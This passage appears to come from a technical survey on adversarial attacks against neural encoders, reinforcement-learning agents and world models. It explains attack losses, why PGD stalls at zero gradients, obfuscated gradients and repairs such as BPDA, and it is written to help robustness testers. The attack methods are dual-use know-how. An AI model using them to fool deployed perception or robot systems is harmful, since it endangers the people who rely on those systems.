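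The group also tested whether the linear explanation of adversarial examples explains this attack. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, f(x) + Jδ, and optimised the perturbation δ on that approximation. When applied to the real network, the perturbation never removed more than about 20% of the distance. An attack on a latent therefore needs to recompute the gradient as the image changes.

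Networks with random weights were about as easy to attack. With random orthonormal weights, 12% of the distance also remained at the late layer at 10 levels. A close latent match may therefore reflect the network's architecture more than what it has learned. However, on a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the attack worked on the class scores but often stalled on the layer before them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted that layer, so that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful measure there.

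*Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) applied the same loss to the encoder of a generative model, on the stated assumption that the model's latent space is approximately Euclidean. Bhosikar and colleagues do not need that assumption for LeWorldModel, because its planner ranks plans by squared Euclidean distance.

### Objectives for agents

An attacker can define the loss on more parts of an agent. The agent's policy π maps an observation to a probability for each action. Many agents also have a critic, which predicts future reward from a situation (written V) or from an action taken in a situation (written Q). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal.

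| Aim | Loss | The attacker | Gradient at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the latent away | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² | raises it | zero |
| Pull it towards another input | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖² | lowers it | usually not zero |
| Lower the predicted value | V(x + δ) | lowers it | usually not zero |
| Cause a bad action | Q(x, π(x + δ)) | lowers it | usually not zero |
| Change the action distribution | KL(π(x) ‖ π(x + δ)) | raises it | zero |

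Pushing the latent away from its original value is a good way to test whether it is stable at all. An attacker who wants the network to represent a particular false scene can instead pull the latent toward the one for that scene. The remaining losses target quantities closer to the agent's behaviour.

The two critic losses pose different problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that V(x + δ) rates the situation shown in the altered input, while the agent is still in the real one. An input that resembles a bad situation need not cause a bad action. Q(x, π(x + δ)) rates the action that the altered input causes, taken in the real situation. The paper also corrects an older attack that used the altered input in both places, as Q(x + δ, π(x + δ)).

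The group compared several attacks on simulated walking robots trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO does not learn a Q function, so for the last column they trained one by observing the finished agent. Every attack on a given robot had the same budget, and lower rewards mean more damage.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Lower V | Policy KL | Learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
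| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

A tester who had only lowered V would have wrongly called two of these three robots robust. A tester who had used only the policy loss would have made the same mistake on Walker2d.

Lowering V can also be a strong attack, however. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried five losses on world-model agents of the Dreamer family, and lowering V did the most damage in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, more than any other loss. This is probably because a Dreamer agent's policy and critic read the same latent, so a perturbation that lowers V also changes the policy's input. A loss that raises the policy's entropy, making its choice of action more random, did the most damage in 28 combinations, so no single objective is reliable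 enough to use alone.

### A start with no gradient

Two of the losses in the first table measure how far an output has moved from its own clean value. Another common loss of this kind is one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered latent. These losses are never negative and equal zero at δ = 0, so the clean input is a minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. Writing z₀ for the clean latent and π₀ for the clean policy, the gradients are:

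- **Squared distance.** The gradient at the latent is 2(z − z₀), which is zero when z = z₀.
- **One minus cosine similarity.** The gradient at the latent is (u cos φ − u₀)/‖z‖, where u and u₀ are z and z₀ scaled to length 1 and φ is the angle between them. At z = z₀ the cosine is 1 and u = u₀, so the two terms cancel.
- **KL divergence from the clean policy.** For a policy that chooses among separate actions, the gradient with respect to each action's logit is that action's new probability minus its clean one. All these differences are zero at the start.

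The transposed Jacobian times a zero vector is zero, so PGD started at the clean input takes a step of sign(0) = 0 and never moves. Larger steps, more steps and momentum make no difference, and FGSM also returns the clean input. The results then make the network look perfectly robust.

Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it compares the output with a fixed label, not with the network's own clean output. Using the plain distance instead of the squared distance does not help, because its gradient at the start is 0/0. Software returns either zero or "not a number" for this gradient, depending on how the code computes the distance.

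Rounding can hide the fault. If the code computes the clean latent in a separate pass, the two latents may differ in the last digit. The gradient is then tiny but not zero, and taking its sign produces a full-length step in an arbitrary direction. The attack may then work on one machine and do nothing on another. A tester can check for the fault by printing the loss and the length of the gradient at the first step.

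### Getting the attack to move

The simplest remedy is to start from a small random δ. Close to the clean input, f(x + δ) is about f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f at x, so the squared distance from f(x) is about ‖Jδ‖² and its gradient is about 2JᵀJδ. Almost any small displacement makes this gradient non-zero, and its size doesn't matter because the sign step uses only the sign of each component.

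In the two-output example, the gradient at the start (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) is (0.18, −0.11, 0.025). With ε = 0.1, PGD moves from there to the corner (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), where the squared distance is 0.1225, the largest in the allowed region. Other starts lead to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where the squared distance is only 0.0625, but PGD stops because the gradient points out of the region. The attack therefore needs restarts even though this encoder is exactly linear. Pulling a linear encoder's latent towards a target doesn't have this problem, because every local minimum of that loss is a global minimum.

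*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) ran the attack on the policy's KL divergence from 50 random points for each of 50,000 states, taking seven steps from each point. Midway through the agents' training, different starts could produce quite different policies, so a single start could have missed the worst case.

Using a target latent also avoids the zero gradient at δ = 0, because the gradient there becomes 2Jᵀ(z₀ − z_target), which is normally not zero. But the attack only tests movement towards the chosen targets, so a tester who wants to know whether the latent can move at all should try several.

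A third remedy is to add random noise to every step. Zhang and colleagues, who noted the zero gradient in 2020, proposed doing this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the original code scaled the noise wrongly. Because of the bug, the method was almost the same as plain gradient ascent from a point with no gradient early in training, when the budget and the steps were very small. Most later codebases built on the original code and inherited the bug.

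Andam and colleagues also tried power iteration. It makes a tiny random displacement δ, computes the gradient there, and moves in the direction of the gradient's sign to the edge of the budget. Since the gradient is about 2JᵀJδ, it favours the directions that J stretches most. One iteration found larger policy changes than ten steps of the noisy method.

Some networks add noise themselves. Dreamer agents draw part of their latent at random, so two passes over the same frame give different latents and a non-zero gradient. If the tester fixes the random numbers to make the two passes comparable, the gradient at the clean frame is zero again. This randomness may explain how attacks in two recent papers worked despite starting at the clean frame. The pseudocode in *ARB4WM* starts there for all its losses, including squared latent distance and policy KL. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)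 gives pseudocode for two rival attacks that start at δ = 0 and increase a divergence from the clean policy. On a deterministic network, attacks using these losses would return the clean frame. Both papers report damage from them, so either random latents or code that differs from the pseudocode must have moved the attacks away from the clean frame.

### Attacking the encoder and leaving out the rest

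The later stages of a system often block gradients. LeWorldModel's planner, for example, repeatedly samples action sequences and keeps the best ones. If the planner receives the image only as a latent, an attacker can target the latent and doesn't need gradients from the planner. An altered image with exactly the latent of a false scene would make the planner act as it would for that scene. Real attacks only approximate that latent, so the tester has to run the planner on the altered image to see whether the match was close enough.

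The argument fails if later stages also receive information by another route, such as a second camera, a joint sensor or a memory of earlier frames, because the attack then controls only part of their input.

An attack that leaves out the later stages also leaves out which latent directions matter to them. To a first approximation, a latent change Δz alters a downstream score by the sum, over all latent values, of each value's change times the score's sensitivity to that value. But Euclidean distance weights all latent values equally. In the two-output example, the perturbation that moves the latent furthest, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), changes it by (0.35, 0). This has no effect if the decision depends only on the second value. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) moves the latent less far but raises the second value by 0.2.

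A failed attack on the encoder is weak evidence that the whole system is robust. If a later stage, such as a policy or a critic, is differentiable, the tester should attack its output as well.

### CIVA and the problem of memory

CIVA, an attack by Wang and colleagues, targets the critic of DreamerV3, an agent that combines each new frame with a recurrent latent carrying information from earlier frames. They argue that this latent dilutes an isolated perturbation, and that running PGD on all 12,288 pixel values of every frame is too slow for an attacker who must act before the agent's next step.

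They therefore prepare the attack in advance. They run eight steps of PGD on each of 600 frames from a recorded episode to lower the critic's predicted value. They stack the perturbations into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the 32 pixel patterns that best reproduce them. These patterns capture over 95% of the perturbations' total squared size. During the live attack, PGD adjusts only the 32 coefficients that mix these patterns. It starts from the previous frame's coefficients and smooths the result over time.

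On a simulated walking task, with a large budget of 24/255, the agent earned 952 points without an attack. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of CIVA:

| Version | Reward | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 704 | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing over time | 697 | 26.8% |
| PGD on all pixels of each frame | 832 | 12.6% |
| 32 random patterns | 887 | 6.9% |
| Loss on predicted immediate reward | 906 | 4.8% |

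The attack began at step 200 of 1,000, so it could have removed at most about 80% of the reward. The last two rows show that the choices of patterns and loss both matter.

The evidence for dilution is weaker. PGD on all pixels can reach every perturbation that CIVA can, so at convergence it would lower the predicted value at least as much. Eight steps per frame may have been too few. CIVA carries its coefficients forward, so its steps add up over many frames, while the full-pixel attack treats each frame independently. A full-pixel attack that also carried its perturbation forward would separate the two explanations, but the group does not report one. One result suggests that persistence helps, since a rival attack that added one fixed pattern to every frame cut the reward by 23.3%, almost as much as CIVA.

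Wang and colleagues report that CIVA needs about a tenth of the time per frame because it adjusts 32 numbers instead of 12,288. This explanation is also incomplete, because each step backpropagates to all the pixels before reducing the gradient to 32 numbers. With the same number of steps, the part that takes the most computation is the same.

CIVA cut the agent's score in the video game Pong from 21 to 3, while the best competing attack cut it to 7. In Crafter, a survival game, CIVA tied with the fixed pattern. The group reports these figures as averages over five episodes, but every Pong score is a whole number and every Crafter score ends in .10. Averages over five episodes would rarely come out that way, so the differences between attacks may be less certain than they look.

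## What must be differentiable between input and latent

At each point it visits, PGD needs a vector g that roughly predicts how the loss will change over the next step. For a step v, the predicted change is g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …. The network does not have to be differentiable everywhere. When the target is a latent, the quality of the prediction depends on the observation-to-latent map, which is every operation from the raw input to the latent, including preprocessing.

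### How far a gradient reaches

For a smooth loss, an inequality limits the error of the prediction. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by a vector of length at most βr, so that β measures how fast the gradient can turn. Then

|L(x + v) − L(x) − g·v| ≤ (β/2)‖v‖².

The proof uses a formula from Bolte and Pauwels (2020), *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*. The change in the loss over a step equals the average of v·∇L along the straight path from x to x + v. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖v‖, so v·∇L differs from v·g by at most βt‖v‖². Since t averages ½ along the path, the change in the loss differs from v·g by at most ½β‖v‖².

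The earlier two-variable loss, a + 0.5b − 3ab, has β = 3. A sign step of size α from the origin has a predicted gain of 1.5α, and the inequality allows an error of up to 3α². The actual error is exactly that large:

| Step size | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0147 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The gradient is correct in every row. The step of 0.5 produced the loop, and the step of 1 is the failed FGSM attack.

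With d input values, a sign step has a squared length of dα². The inequality therefore guarantees progress only if α is below 2‖g‖₁/(βd), where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Practitioners don't usually set α this way, because β is hard to compute for a real network and the bound assumes the worst case. But the formula shows that a correct gradient can be useless when β is large.

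### Four conditions

| Condition | Example | What PGD gets |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable everywhere | weighted sum, softmax | a true gradient at every point |
| Differentiable almost everywhere | ReLU(t) = max(0, t) | a true gradient except exactly at a kink |
| The gradient exists but is zero | rounding, argmax (picking the largest score) | no direction, although the output can jump |
| The gradient holds only over distances shorter than a step | fast ripples on a slope | a true gradient that mispredicts the step |

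A function can be differentiable everywhere and still have a gradient that is almost useless to PGD. The function t + 0.01·sin(1000t) rises over every rightward step longer than 0.02, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000t), is negative at 47% of points. Each ripple is 0.0063 wide, which is shorter than a typical PGD step of 2/255 (about 0.0078), so the derivative gives almost no information about where the step will end. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "shattered gradients" for nonexistent or incorrect gradients, including those of differentiable operations where following the gradient does not lead to a higher loss.

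A ReLU network does not satisfy the smoothness inequality for any finite β, because its gradient jumps at each kink. The averaging formula still holds, as Bolte and Pauwels proved for continuous functions that combine ordinary smooth pieces. The error of a step then depends on how much the gradient changes on average along the path, so many small jumps that cancel add little error.

The formula fails for rounding to whole numbers. As the input goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined. An attacker could compute the derivative at every other point on the path and still not learn that the output had changed. Jumps are therefore a much more serious obstacle to PGD than kinks.

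### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to a program one operation at a time, and backpropagation is its usual form. ReLU has no derivative at t = 0, because its slope changes there from 0 to 1, but the common libraries return 0 at that point.

Bolte and Pauwels showed that the derivative backpropagation returns at a kink depends on how the program is written. ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t) for every t, but at zero TensorFlow returns 1 for the derivative of the first expression and ½ for the derivative of their average. The result can also lie outside the range of the slopes on the two sides. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* gives the example 2·ReLU(t) − ⅓·ReLU(−t), which has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right, while backpropagation returns 0 at zero. PGD would stop at that point although the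 function is rising.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that an earlier operation can send every input to the kink of a later one. For example, if the first operation always outputs ½ and the next computes ReLU(y − ½), the ReLU is at its kink whatever the input. This is a gap in the usual argument that an input almost never lands exactly on a kink.

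A milder version can occur in image networks, where a convolution without a bias term turns an all-black patch into exact zeros. If a ReLU follows directly, backpropagation returns a zero gradient for pixels deep inside a black area, even where brightening them would change the output. Starting the attack from a randomly perturbed image removes the problem.

Lee, Yu and colleagues closed the gap with a stronger condition. A function meets it if we can divide its inputs into regions, with boundaries given by analytic functions, so that the function is analytic in each region. (An analytic function equals its Taylor series around every point.) They proved that automatic differentiation then returns the true derivative for almost all inputs, and they knew of no operation in practical use that fails the condition. But rounding also meets the condition, and its true derivative is zero almost everywhere,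 so a correct gradient may not be useful.

A guarantee for "almost all inputs" is also weaker than it sounds on a computer. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, point out that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so all of them could be exceptions. They wrote a program for which this happens. For networks in which every neuron has its own bias, they proved that automatic differentiation is correct wherever the network is differentiable. Their theorem covers derivatives with respect to the weights, not the derivatives with respect to the input that PGD uses.

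Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, measured how often the value chosen for ReLU′(0) changes the gradients. They gave a small network 1,000 random sets of weights and, for each set, compared backpropagation with ReLU′(0) = 0 and ReLU′(0) = 1 over the whole MNIST data set. At 64-bit precision the results never differed. At 32 bits they differed somewhere in the data for 40% of the weight sets, and at 16 bits for all of them. These gradients were again for the weights, and at 32 bits the choice affected few batches of images. Kinks are therefore unlikely to ruin an attack at 32 bits, but a tester who runs PGD at 16 bits should repeat part of it at higher precision.

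The square root causes a more visible failure. Its slope grows without limit as its input approaches zero, and Lee, Yu and colleagues report that TensorFlow and PyTorch return infinity for the derivative at zero. The chain rule may then multiply infinity by zero, which gives "not a number". This is how the plain Euclidean distance can produce a "not a number" gradient at the clean input, where the distance is zero.

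### Convolution, attention and resizing

A **convolution** computes weighted sums of neighbouring values. Its Jacobian consists of the weights and does not depend on the input, so backpropagation computes the gradient through it exactly.

**Attention** averages a set of vectors, with weights given by a softmax over similarity scores. It is differentiable everywhere, but when one weight is close to 1, very little gradient passes through the scores, though gradient still passes through the averaged vectors. A softmax weight p changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

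**Resizing** is also a weighted sum if it uses bilinear interpolation, which blends nearby pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing instead copies some pixels and drops the rest when it shrinks an image. If it halves the width and height, three pixels in four correctly get a zero gradient, because they have no influence on the network. A more common difficulty is that many programs resize images in a separate library before the network's software starts recording operations. The tester then has to rewrite the resizing in the network's software or attack the resized image, which changes the threat model.

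### Rounding, JPEG and tokens

**Rounding to 8 bits** has a zero derivative almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies by that zero, so one rounding operation on the only path from the pixels to the latent removes the entire gradient, but rounding barely changes an L∞ perturbation of 8/255, as shown earlier.

**JPEG compression** converts the colours, splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns. These operations are linear. JPEG then divides each pattern's strength by a number from a table and rounds the result. The rounding blocks the gradient and can also erase part of the attack. If the table entry is 40, a pattern with strength 0 is still rounded to 0 until the perturbation has changed its strength by 20. Some of the robustness that JPEG appears to add may therefore be real.

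**Text tokenisation** replaces pieces of text with whole numbers and looks up a vector for each number. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so an L∞ budget has no meaning for it. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the vectors, but a slightly moved vector usually matches no token in the table. In image models, "token" often means a vector that the network computes as a weighted sum of the pixels in a patch. These tokens are continuous and pass a gradient, as in the attack on PaliGemma 2.

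**Vector quantisation** makes an image encoder's continuous output discrete by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The output stays constant until a vector crosses the boundary between two entries, and then it jumps. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) avoided the jump by attacking the vectors before quantisation, using the squared distance from their clean values as the loss. This attack needs neither labels nor the codebook.

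*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the tokens is enough to do harm by comparing two attacks on MedITok, a quantising encoder for medical images. The first attack rewarded moving each vector only until its token changed, while the second rewarded moving it further. With a budget of one grey level, both changed about 99% of tokens. A simple classifier that read the quantised vectors had an AUC of 0.919 on clean images. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.) The first attack lowered the AUC to 0.868. The second moved the vectors about twice as far and lowered it to 0.239. An attacker therefore loses little by maximising the distance, which has a useful gradient, instead of the token count, which does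 not.

The gradient's path also determined which AUC fell most. When the gradient passed back through a classifier, the decoder and the quantiser, the classifier's AUC on decoded images fell to 0.000, but the AUC on the quantised vectors fell only to 0.744. The attack that kept pushing the vectors had the opposite effect and left the AUC on decoded images at 0.923.

### Random sampling

Many encoders output a distribution and draw the latent from it. For a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x), the program can draw a random number ξ first and then compute

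z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ξ.

Reparameterisation treats the randomness as a separate input ξ, so the latent z is a differentiable function of x when ξ is fixed. The gradient changes with each draw of ξ, so an attack on the average behaviour has to average the gradient over several draws.

A random choice between separate categories can't be written as a function of the input and independent noise without a jump. Suppose a latent value is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. The program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is below p(x). For a fixed u, the output changes only where p(x) crosses u, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. But the average output is p(x), which may have a useful gradient. The attacker can use that gradient by defining the loss on the probabilities instead of on the draw.

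### Recurrence and many-step diffusion

In a recurrent network, the gradient passes through only one update if the attacker alters the current frame to change the current latent. If the attacker alters an early frame to change a later latent, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the updates in between. If each update scales the gradient by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 117 times larger.

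PGD's sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so moderate shrinking or growth is harmless, but chaotic growth can make the gradient's linear prediction fail within a single step. Suppose each update doubles small differences while the latent value stays between 0 and 1. After 20 updates the derivative is about a million, so the linear prediction can hold only over about a millionth of the input range. A pixel step of 2/255 is about 8,000 times that distance.

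*PIPPS* argues that clipping large gradients does not solve this problem, because the direction has become random. Taking the sign fails for the same reason. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) concludes that gradients through recurrent systems are useful when the recurrent Jacobian has small eigenvalues, meaning that an update does not stretch differences much. Cutting the gradient between updates stops it from growing but introduces error. For networks trained together with a physics simulator, *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) finds that this error grows with the square of the number of steps.

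A diffusion model generates or cleans an image by running a denoising network many times. Each run is differentiable, so the whole chain is too. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three practical obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory and randomness. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every run. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that backpropagating through only five runs of one model on 256 × 256 images takes up to 25 GB of memory.

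Checkpointing solves the memory problem without changing the gradient. The program stores only a few values and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which takes more time. According to *ADBM* (2024), the designers of DiffPure, a defence that cleans images by diffusion, tested it with an approximate gradient that later work found to be flawed. Others then computed the full gradient with checkpointing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) sends an exact gradient through every denoising run of several such defences and needs a substitute only for the JPEG step. Short chains may not need checkpointing. *Keep It Real* (2025), for example, differentiates directly through a defence with nine diffusion steps.

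### Planners

A sampling-based planner, such as LeWorldModel's, uses an argmax to choose the best of its candidate action sequences, so the chosen actions have zero gradient with respect to the image. The scores it compares are usually differentiable. If the tester fixes the candidates and the random numbers, PGD can raise a bad candidate's score relative to the score of the planner's original choice, just as a margin loss does with logits. The tester then has to check the attack on the complete planner, which may generate other candidates.

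Some planners improve a single action sequence by gradient steps. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes the gradient through a loop of such steps as well defined, but unstable and memory-intensive. Most learning methods that use this gradient stop after tens of iterations.

### Obstacles in the code

A gradient can be missing because an operation is not differentiable, or because the software does not compute the gradient of a differentiable one. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) encountered both problems in robot models that predict the near future before acting.

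One of these models, LingBot-VA, uses a diffusion process to generate the imagined future as a continuous latent. The map from camera frame to latent is differentiable throughout, so the group could run ordinary PGD, and it measured a gradient length of about 0.094. Another model, RynnVLA-002, imagines the future in discrete tokens from a codebook. The group could still compute gradients for its image and action losses, probably because such losses use the scores of all possible tokens. Discrete tokens block the gradient only when it must pass through the chosen token to a later stage.

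The software obstacle was a cache of intermediate attention results, which models of this kind store to avoid recomputing them. When the actions were computed from the imagined future through a cache that the code overwrote in place, the gradient length was exactly zero. Copying a number into memory has a derivative of 1, so a gradient exists mathematically, but the program had lost it. The group switched to an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs alone.

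PyTorch computes gradients by recording each operation in a graph and going through it backwards. *Autograd mechanics* explains that PyTorch never records operations in "no-grad" mode, which programmers use to save memory. PyTorch raises an error if code overwrites a value that the backward pass needs, but this check covers only recorded operations. A cache filled in no-grad mode can therefore cut the graph without any warning.

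Chen and colleagues also froze all parameters, including those of the text encoder, and ran every reset of the model in no-grad mode. Without these precautions, the text encoder's output stays in memory with its graph. The first backward pass discards the values stored in that graph, so the second one fails. No-grad mode is safe for the reset because the instruction text does not depend on the pixels. Using it around the image encoder would remove the gradient that the attack needs.

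The loss can also make the gradient zero. The group's untargeted loss is one minus the cosine similarity to the clean imagined future, and their pseudocode starts the attack at the clean frame. With fixed random numbers, the gradient at that start is zero, as described earlier, and repairing the cache would not help.

Partial cuts are harder to notice than a zero. *CLIPure* (2025) presents a defence that cleans an input with several gradient steps of its own before classifying it. Each step computes

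z_new = z − η∇G(z),

where G is the defence's own loss and η its step size. The gradient of the attack has two routes through this formula, one through z and one through ∇G(z). By default, PyTorch treats an inner gradient such as ∇G(z) as a constant, which leaves only the first route. An attack then runs without errors and follows a wrong gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, restored the second route with one setting, create_graph=True. The robust accuracy of CLIPure's two versions on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

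Wesego and Rooshenas's own defence also did worse against attacks that used the full gradient. One version had 88.3% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with an approximate gradient, and 71.1% on 128 images when the attacks used the full gradient. The second test also used a stronger set of attacks, so the gradient may explain only part of the difference.

A tester can find such faults by comparing predicted and actual changes in the loss. The comparison should start from a random point near the clean input, use 64-bit precision and keep all random numbers fixed.

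| Gradient | Tiny displacement | Attack-sized step | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | loss changes | loss changes | the code has cut the graph |
| Zero | no change | loss jumps | rounding, argmax or quantisation |
| Zero | no change | no change | the input has no influence here |
| Not zero | prediction wrong | prediction wrong | a partial cut, or a kink |
| Not zero | prediction right | prediction wrong | the gradient holds only over a shorter distance |

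### Whether adversarial examples need a gradient

The definition of an adversarial example does not involve a derivative, so adversarial examples can exist even where PGD has no gradient to follow. If the earlier classifier with three weights outputs only its label, not its score, the output is constant on each side of the decision boundary. Its gradient there is zero, and PGD on the label never moves. The inputs (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) still give a score of −0.15 and the wrong label.

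Attacks can also succeed on real systems that lack useful gradients. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked classifiers built on UniTok, a quantising encoder, by using a stand-in gradient for the quantiser. With a budget of 2/255, average accuracy over three data sets fell from 84.1% to 0%. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set.

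PGD needs a usable gradient to search for a perturbation, but having one does not guarantee that a successful perturbation exists. That depends only on the network's outputs within the perturbation budget. For example, a network that gives every image the same latent is differentiable everywhere, but no perturbation can change its latent. If the gradient is zero or wrong, a failed PGD run is not evidence of robustness, and the tester needs a substitute gradient or an attack that doesn't use gradients.

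## When the gradient is missing or misleading

A PGD run can fail because the gradient is bad or because the network resists the attack. The measured accuracy may be the same in both cases, so the tester needs other signs to tell them apart.

### Signs of a faulty gradient

The check that takes the least compute is to measure the gradient's length at the first few steps, which exposes the exact zeros described earlier. A small nonzero gradient is harmless for sign steps and normalised steps, but a large one can be misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plots the loss along the gradient direction for several networks trained on CIFAR-10. On some of them, the loss rose steeply close to the image and then dropped again, so the gradient was large but predicted the change in loss only over a tiny distance.

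A second check applies the earlier comparison of predicted and actual changes in the loss to the attack's own next step. For a step of size r in direction v, the predicted slope is g·v and the measured slope is

(L(x + rv) − L(x − rv)) / 2r.

A large prediction with a measurement near zero or below it means that the gradient does not hold over a whole step.

The other signs come from comparing attacks with each other. Athalye and colleagues list five:

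- **FGSM does better than PGD.** PGD can repeat whatever one step achieves, so it must have got stuck, or its steps were too short.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** An attacker with the weights can also run every black-box attack, so the gradient was a hindrance.
- **Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget.** At ε = 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else.
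- **A larger budget does not bring more success.** Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so accuracy should never rise with the budget and should fall clearly when the budget grows a lot.
- **Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails.** About 100,000 random points within the budget are enough for this test.

Gomes adds a sixth sign, a very large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. It also points to a misleading gradient at the clean image, although it looks like the reverse of the first sign. His measurements at 8/255 show the signs in practice. SPSA is a black-box method explained below, and AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks.

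| How the network was trained | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD images, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| On FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| With gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| By Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained on FGSM images labelled FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones. PGD moved past the misleading region and fooled it every time.

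Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, is harder to diagnose. FGSM, PGD and SPSA all give a robust accuracy of about 75%, and only AutoAttack reveals that the network is vulnerable on almost half of the inputs counted as robust. Two of the warning signs did appear. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy under PGD only to 70.0%, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation still left 4.0%. The black-box comparison did not reveal the problem because SPSA, run with 256 samples and 15 steps, was too weak. A black-box attack that beats a gradient-based one is therefore evidence of a faulty gradient, but failure to beat it is little evidence that the gradient is sound.

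### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients by cause. *Shattered* gradients come from operations such as rounding, or from numerical faults. *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness in the network or its preprocessing. *Vanishing and exploding* gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop.

The repair depends on why the gradient fails. A tester can replace a shattered derivative with a smooth one, average a stochastic gradient over many draws, or use a change of variables to avoid differentiating through a long loop. Methods that use only the network's outputs work in all three cases, but they take much more computation.

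### A stand-in for the backward pass

Suppose the network computes f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step that blocks the gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works as follows.

1. Run the real g and then f, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of g.
3. Continue to x through the derivative of a smooth stand-in for g.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on x, project, and repeat.

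The simplest stand-in is the identity, which passes the gradient back unchanged. This method, called the straight-through estimator, suits any g whose output is close to its input, such as rounding, JPEG compression or noise removal.

The earlier three-weight classifier, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, shows how it works. Suppose the system first rounds every input to the nearest tenth. The clean inputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) still score 0.9, but the true gradient is now zero. The straight-through gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), as if there were no rounding. The attack lowers the score in sign steps of 0.04, with ε = 0.3:

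| Steps | Inputs before rounding | Inputs after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.40) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.90 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.34, 0.36) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.90 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.38, 0.32) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.55 |
| 4 | (0.34, 0.46, 0.24) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| 7 | (0.22, 0.58, 0.12) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | −0.15 |

The first step does not change the rounded input that the classifier receives. The attack still works because it keeps the unrounded input between steps, so small changes add up until they cross a rounding boundary.

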